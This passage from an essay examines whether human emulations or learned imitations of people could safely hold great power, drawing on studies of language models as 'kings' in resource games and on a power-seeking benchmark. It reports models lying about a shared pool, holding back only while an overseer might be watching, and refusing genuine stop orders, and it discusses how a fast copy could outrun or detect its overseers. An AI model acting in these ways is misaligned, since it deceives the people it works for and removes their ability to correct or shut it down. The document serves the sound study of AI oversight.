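Herd would prefer that nobody build such AI until people understand it better. He defends concentrated power mainly because he fears the alternative more, in which many people control AI systems that can invent new weapons and build still more powerful AI. That world would be safe only if every new weapon had a defence, or if somebody watched everyone closely enough to stop the weapons being built. The watcher would then hold the concentrated power that spreading control was supposed to prevent.

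cousin_it replies that everyone else's technology improves too. One person's AI could find a cure for a virus that another person made in a basement, and states could detect larger weapons. He also warns that several rival overlords would be worse than one, because those who spent resources on ordinary people would lose to those who didn't. He too would rather nobody built obedient superintelligence. The two men disagree about which of two bad options is worse, so a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe does not by itself refute Herd, but it does mean that his case depends on how dangerous the other option is.

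### Safe people and unchecked people

Herd's optimism, like Dearnaley's pessimism, is an extrapolation. Dearnaley starts from autocrats, who had few checks on them but were in constant danger, while Herd starts from people who are comfortable and safe. He notes that most people are kind to children and pets, and that happy or fulfilled people seem almost never to abuse those in their power. But these people have neighbours and courts to answer to and relationships they could lose, and their good behaviour may depend partly on these.

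If unchecked power differs in kind, both forecasts are weaker. A cause that made dictators cruel may disappear, so their record is no longer good evidence that a secure ruler would be cruel. The causes that keep comfortable people decent may disappear too. Herd uses the first point against the historical record, but the second weakens his own evidence just as much.

Pet owners come closest to having both security and great power over others, since they have little to fear from a dog and can control most of its life. Many of them love their dogs and spend a lot of money on them. They also decide where the dog lives and often have it neutered for its own good. Someone who expects a secure ruler to be kind can cite this example, and so can someone who worries about what that kindness would involve.

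The fourth premise probably fails for cruelty that came from fear of rivals or the need for labour, provided the ruler's power is secure and machines do the work. It may still hold for whatever led students to take money from their followers even when their own positions were completely safe. The cause could be ordinary greed, which abundance might satisfy, or a weaker reluctance to hurt people, which abundance would not restore, and the experiments do not establish which.

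## Human imitations that run faster than their overseers

The argument's fifth premise is that a human imitation would inherit whatever led the students in the money games to take money from followers who could do nothing to them. This is a safer assumption about an emulation than about a system that has learned from records of what a person did.

### Copying causes and copying records

An emulation copies the mechanisms that produce a person's behaviour. If great power would make a woman cruel, some process in her brain would cause the change, and a faithful emulation of her would contain that process even if nobody knew what it was. The copy might lose part of the effect if its engineers reproduced her neurons but not her hormones. Otherwise, the forecaster only has to predict how she herself would behave with unlimited authority.

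A learned imitation copies behaviour that somebody has recorded. No record shows a person with unlimited authority, so in that position the system has to extrapolate, and how it does so depends on its design and training as well as on the person. Let *B*(*x*) be the probability that she would act selfishly with an amount of power *x*, and *M*(*x*) the probability for her imitation. Then

*M*(*x*) = *B*(*x*) + [*M*(*x*) − *B*(*x*)].

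Successful training keeps the gap between the system's behavior and the imitated person's close to zero at the levels of power in her record, but nothing keeps it there at higher levels. The forecaster therefore has to extrapolate both how she would behave with more power and how far the system would differ from her.

That gap could be very large. Suppose her record covers only groups of one and three followers, and that she would in fact follow the ceiling curve, which gives a 65 per cent chance of acting selfishly with eight billion followers. A system that had learned the straight curve and one that had learned the bent curve would both match her record perfectly, but as world ruler the first would always act selfishly and the second never would. Her friends could not tell which system they had by comparing it with the woman they knew.

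Adding general human writing to the training data would not settle this. That writing includes thousands of accounts of kings and dictators, real and fictional, so the system may learn how tyrants in books behave rather than how she would. Wyeth, who would train an imitation on a person's actions and brain recordings, also considers this kind of generalisation the main technical obstacle.

### An adaptation for small bands

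Yudkowsky, who was willing to give Christiano temporary control of the universe, has also suggested why power corrupts people. In his account, an ancestor who became chief and used the position to take several wives and feed his own children well left more descendants. But a man who announced this plan would have won few supporters, and he would have had trouble hiding it because people are imperfect liars. Natural selection could instead have favored young rebels who sincerely believed that the old chief was corrupt and that the tribe needed them to replace him. Without having planned it, they would enjoy power once in charge and feel that they deserved its rewards.

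If Yudkowsky is right, a candidate's sincerity is poor evidence of how her copy would behave, because she would not know about the tendency either. He warns against thinking of corrupt rulers as mutants who differ from everyone else. He has also argued that the tendency comes from particular circuits that evolved in humans, so an AI written from scratch would not develop it by accident. An emulation would have those circuits.

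Yudkowsky accepts that some people will call this a just-so story. He considers it a more serious problem that hunter-gatherer bands seem to have been fairly egalitarian and to have stopped anyone from rising far above the rest. Nobody in those bands ruled more than a small number of people, so the explanation doesn't cover what the adaptation would do in someone who ruled billions.

Power might affect a person with unlimited authority in the usual way. If the effect depends on deference from the people nearby and the absence of anyone who could retaliate, a world ruler who deals personally with a hundred people would get much the same signals as a chief, and the effect would level off at a fairly small scale.

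One reader of Yudkowsky's essay proposed that a mechanism for making the most of a little power might instead misfire when it suddenly receives a lot, as an appetite for sugar does in a world full of sweets. Another pointed out that Hitler and Stalin do not fit the original story very well. They had nearly total power and used it to gain more power and hurt supposed enemies, with little interest in personal luxury.

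The adaptation might also never be triggered. An emulation that governed through software might never see anyone bow to it, and it could not have children. But Yudkowsky's own experience, though only one man's introspection, suggests that little is needed to trigger the adaptation. After a journalist had written an unfair article about him, he wrote his own account and realised that he could make the man look bad without anyone challenging him. The thought gave him a rush of pleasure that took a few minutes to fade, even though the journalist was not in the room and Yudkowsky had not yet used any power over him.

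He concluded that people can resist the temptation, but not that someone who has resisted it once would make a safe tyrant. He admired George Washington more for refusing a crown than for his conduct in office. He lent the keys expecting to get them back, which fits this view.

### Leaving out envy

In a comment on Yudkowsky's remark about the keys, Byrnes suggested that people who knew how to make virtual humans would probably also know how to make them without envy, teenage angst or a drive for status. If those drives are what make power corrupting, the fifth premise would not hold for virtual humans made without them.

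One objection is that such a system is no longer a faithful copy, so it lacks the guarantee that attracted Yudkowsky to exact imitation. Byrnes himself worries that adult social emotions may be so connected that removing the bad ones would damage the rest. For example, a ruler without a drive for status would not care about being admired, so she would have less reason to silence her critics, but also less reason to please anyone.

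Engineers could run the edited and unedited copies through identical situations and compare them, which no psychologist can do with a person. This would give better evidence about the effect of the edit than any of the human studies, though only for the situations the engineers tested.

### Language models as bosses and kings

Language models are the closest things to learned imitations that researchers can test today. Developers train them on huge amounts of human writing and then train them further to be helpful. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gave such models different amounts of power over a shared resource, following an experiment with people in *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011).

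The human experiment used 70 anonymous groups of four students, and each group played once. In one version, a group began with a common pool of $120, from which each player could take up to $30. Every $3 a player took was worth only $1 to him, and the four shared whatever remained equally. A player who took $3 gained $1 and lost a 75-cent share of the pool, so he ended up 25 cents better off, but the group lost $2. Some groups had a "boss", who moved last after seeing what the other three had taken. Others had a "king", who also moved last and could take everything that was left.

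A boss made no detectable difference to what groups earned from the common pool, but a king reduced their earnings considerably. The three "peasants" left about $70 in the pool on average, and the king took about $48 of it. The group ended up with roughly $55. It would have had $120 if no one had taken anything, and $40 if everyone had taken as much as possible.

Kings behaved much better in a paired version of the game with the same possible payoffs. Each player started with $10 of his own and could contribute to a group fund, which the researchers tripled. Kings took only 63 cents from the fund on average. Cox and colleagues attribute the difference to reciprocity, since the peasants had given up their own money in this version but had already taken from the common pool in the other. Someone who had only seen a king respect other people's contributions would have misjudged what he would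 do with common property.

Borah replaced the students with copies of a language model and extended the common-pool game to twelve rounds. Whatever remained after each round doubled, up to $120, but the pool collapsed if less than $12 was left. Eleven models played each version five times. The share of games in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds was 34.5 per cent lower with a boss than with four equal players, and 72.7 per cent lower with a king. It was 87.3 per cent lower with a king who could also lie to the peasants about the size of the pool. Borah checked six models for lying, and their kings gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds.

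The same model played every role in a game, so selection cannot explain why its leaders and followers differed. GPT-5, for example, took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in 8 per cent of its turns as a worker and in all of its turns as a boss, although both roles had the same $30 limit. GPT-5 groups with a boss kept their pools going and earned slightly more in total than those without one, but when GPT-5 was king, the pool lasted about four rounds.

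#### How the models compare with people

Human kings took $48.16 in the first round. Cox and colleagues report $18.16, which is only the amount that kings took beyond the ordinary $30 limit. Borah treats it as the full amount and so reports that GPT-4o, which took $17.40, came closest to human kings. Cox and colleagues' figure of $13.41 for what peasants left is an amount per peasant, because a king could not have taken even $18.16 from a total pool of $13.41. Borah's figures for the models make sense only if they are also per peasant. The table shows the first round on that basis.

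| King | Left by the peasants | Taken by the king | Share taken | Average rounds the pool lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | $70 | $48 | 69% | One-round game |
| GPT-4o | $84 | $17 | 21% | 12.0 |
| o3 | $61 | $13 | 21% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 | $73 | $26 | 35% | 3.8 |
| o4-mini | $39 | $29 | 74% | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $75 | $60 | 80% | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $76 | $73 | 96% | 1.0 |

GPT-4o was therefore much more restrained than the students. But the comparison is unfair to the students, because they had no later rounds in which restraint could benefit them. In *Power Asymmetry in Repeated Play of Provision and Appropriation Games*, Cox, Sadiraj and Walker (2024) had people play repeatedly and again found that unequal power made groups less efficient, especially when they were taking from a common resource. That experiment would be a better benchmark for the models.

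The greediest models also probably weren't serving their own interests. Suppose the peasants leave $84 each round. A king who takes it all gets $28 and ends the game. If he takes $24 instead, the remaining $60 grows back to $120, and he earns $23 a round, or $276 over twelve rounds. A purely selfish king should therefore preserve the pool. When Borah asked the six models in the table about the sustainable strategy directly, they chose it 92 to 96 per cent of the time, yet most destroyed the pool when they played.

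The more capable kings raise a different worry. In the surviving games that Borah describes in detail, GPT-4o and o3 took little until the twelfth round, then took a large share. They held back only while the pool still had a future. An overseer who watched only the first eleven rounds would have thought very well of them.

The word "king" might have prompted the models to act like kings in stories. Borah tested this by calling the king "Agent D" and the peasants "Agent A". GPT-4o still preserved the pool and GPT-4o-mini still emptied it almost at once, so the label does not explain those two models' behaviour.

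### Sounding powerful and seeking power

A model can reproduce some effects of power without having any power. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave six models unequal roles, such as school principal and teacher, and had them talk to each other. GPT-4.1 used words like "we" more often when it played the senior person than when it played the junior one (3.7 per cent of its words, compared with 2.9 per cent), and words like "I" less often (1.7 per cent, compared with 2.3 per cent). Three of the other five models showed the same pattern.

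Researchers found a similar pattern in the speeches of leaders with hubris syndrome. The principal in these conversations had no power over the teacher, so the model had presumably learned how senior people talk. A model trained to imitate a leader could likewise pick up her manner without the psychological process behind it, or behave badly without showing that manner.

Vijjini and colleagues also had one character ask the other for something unsafe. All six models agreed slightly more often when the request came from a superior. The rate rose from 6.1 to 9.8 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 5.2 to 7.4 per cent for GPT-5. Machine subordinates like these would refuse most harmful orders, but they would be slightly less likely to refuse a ruler because of the ruler's rank.

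None of these experiments measured whether a model seeks power, as distinct from how power changes it. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) studied power-seeking by having seven models administer a Linux computer through 2,800 routine tasks. The researchers looked for attempts to gain resources, avoid oversight or resist shutdown beyond what the work required.

After correcting for errors by the automated judge, Azarm and colleagues estimated that the models sought power in 0 to 5.6 per cent of tasks. The highest figure was for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often started the next job in the queue without being told to, and they attribute some of this to confusion. These low rates are reassuring about models that might try to take control, but they are little evidence of what a model would do with control that people had given it, as Borah gave it to the kings.

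### What these models can show about a copy

Borah's models all learned from human writing, but as kings under the same rules, they took anything from 21 to 96 per cent of what was left. Learning from people evidently does not determine how a system behaves with power. The details of its training matter a great deal, as the second extrapolation suggests.

None of the models was an imitation of a particular person, however. Their developers had trained them to be helpful and to refuse certain requests, and some models' training data may have included descriptions of similar games. A faithful imitation of a kind woman might behave quite differently from all of them. The players in these games had authority only over a simulated pool of money.

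The games also could not show a lasting change like the one Owen describes in politicians, because the models did not learn between rounds as a person does. Each received a summary of earlier rounds, but its underlying network stayed the same. A copy that governed for long would probably have to keep learning, and what it learned could change it. How much it changed might depend on how long it had been in power by its own clock.

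### Overnight for a fast copy

The *speed-up factor* is the number of subjective years an agent lives through in one calendar year. The table shows how long some ordinary delays would last for a copy.

| Time outside | Factor of 10 | Factor of 1,000 | Factor of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 10 minutes | 17 hours | 7 days |
| Eight hours | 3 days | 333 days | 9 years |
| One week | 10 weeks | 19 years | 192 years |
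| A four-year term | 40 years | 4,000 years | 40,000 years |

If a copy ran 1,000 times faster than the committee overseeing it, it would be left alone for most of a subjective year while the committee slept for eight hours. The committee might still have the legal right to overrule it in the morning. Because the Polity scale records formal limits, such a copy could score as being as constrained as an elected president, even though it would be unchecked for long periods.

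Suppose that a leader makes one important decision an hour and that her overseers need eight hours to notice a bad one and stop her. She would make eight decisions in that time, while a copy of her running 1,000 times faster would make 8,000. To limit the copy to eight, the overseers would have to react within 29 seconds. They could instead insist on approving every decision beforehand. But if each approval took eight hours, the copy could make only three decisions a day and would wait nearly a year of subjective time for each.

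The outside world would also slow the copy down. In one night it could spend a subjective year planning a prison, but builders would still need months to put it up, and the overseers could cancel the plan the next morning. Speed is most dangerous where decisions take effect electronically, as in banking, communications and automated weapons. Even elsewhere, the copy would have had far more time than its overseers to think through their possible responses.

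Another possibility is to use faster overseers, which might themselves be copies. People would then have to trust these overseers for the same reasons, and with the same lack of evidence, as the copy they were supposed to control.

The copy would also soon experience more time in power than any human ruler has. Louis XIV reigned for 72 years, which a copy running 1,000 times faster would live through in 26 days. Studies of long-serving dictators provide little evidence about what would happen after that, or about whether the effects of long rule depend on calendar time or on time as the ruler experiences it. If rulers get worse because they become used to deference, experienced time may be what matters. But if they get worse because they grow old, or because officials gradually learn to hide bad news from them, a copy could experience centuries in office without the same decline.

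A ten-minute conversation with a human would last a week for the copy, and the copy would age almost three years for every day its original aged. Ordinary company may help to keep people decent, and the copy would get very little of it unless it lived among other copies running at the same speed.

### How far values might drift

A commenter on Wyeth's proposal doubts that a fast copy of a person would keep that person's values. The commenter's own values have changed over the past ten years, and a copy running much faster would have different experiences and diverge much sooner. He can easily imagine being horrified by a version of himself several centuries older. Wyeth replies that people usually approve of how their values have changed, that he feels protective towards his younger self, and that minds become much more stable once they mature.

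The commenter thinks most of that approval is nearly tautological, because people judge the change by the values they ended up with. A better test would be whether the younger person would have approved. This is surely the right test for someone choosing whom to copy, since she knows only that person's current values.

How far the copy would drift depends on the pattern of change. If its values moved steadily in one direction, they would move 400 times as far in 4,000 years as in ten. If each year's change were random and independent of the last, the typical distance would grow with the square root of time, making it √(4,000/10) = 20 times as large. If Wyeth is right about mature minds, the values might stay near where they began. Psychologists can follow people for several decades to see which pattern fits best, but they cannot check whether a personality that has been stable for forty years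 would remain so for 4,000.

As the copy drifted, it might become wiser or kinder, or lose interest in governing, rather than become corrupt. But the longer it ran, the less its behaviour would depend on the qualities for which people had chosen the original.

### Pausing and resetting the copy

One reply is that overseers could pause a copy whenever they slept, so that an eight-hour delay lasted no time for the copy. If they ran it for about 86 seconds a day, it would do one day's thinking each day, much like a human official, and would experience a four-year term as four years. It would still be valuable in emergencies, because thirty minutes' warning of a missile would give it almost three weeks to think.

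Resetting the copy would allow it to do more work. The overseers could restore it every subjective month to its state on the day they made it, so no version would hold power or drift for more than a month. However, each new version would need to know what its predecessors had been doing. If they left it notes, the notes could pass on their plans, suspicions and grudges, and the drift would continue despite the resets.

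A reset also doesn't prevent effects that appear quickly. Leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' study became more selfish within a single session, and several of the kings in Borah's study emptied the pool in the first round. If power affects the copy within its first hour, it would affect a fresh version just as quickly. Resetting protects best against slow changes, such as hubris that builds up over years.

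Overseers could test a human imitation in a way they cannot test a human candidate. They could start the same copy a thousand times in simulated worlds where it seemed to hold unlimited power, and see how often it abused that power. The results would be convincing only if the copy could not tell that the world was simulated, and a careful copy with a lot of time to think might well suspect that it was.

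Pausing and resetting both require the copy to stop when the overseers want it to. In the SysAdmin experiment, Azarm and colleagues sometimes sent the models a genuine security order, with the correct code, to abandon their work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of these orders, usually because it thought someone was trying to trick it, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 per cent of its runs. The judge did not detect more power-seeking when the models were warned that poor results would lead to their termination. But a human copy might see a reset as close to death, and have a stronger reason than these models to doubt the order.

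The overseers could avoid relying on the copy's cooperation by controlling its hardware directly. The copy's authority would then be checked, and whoever could switch the copy off would have power over it.
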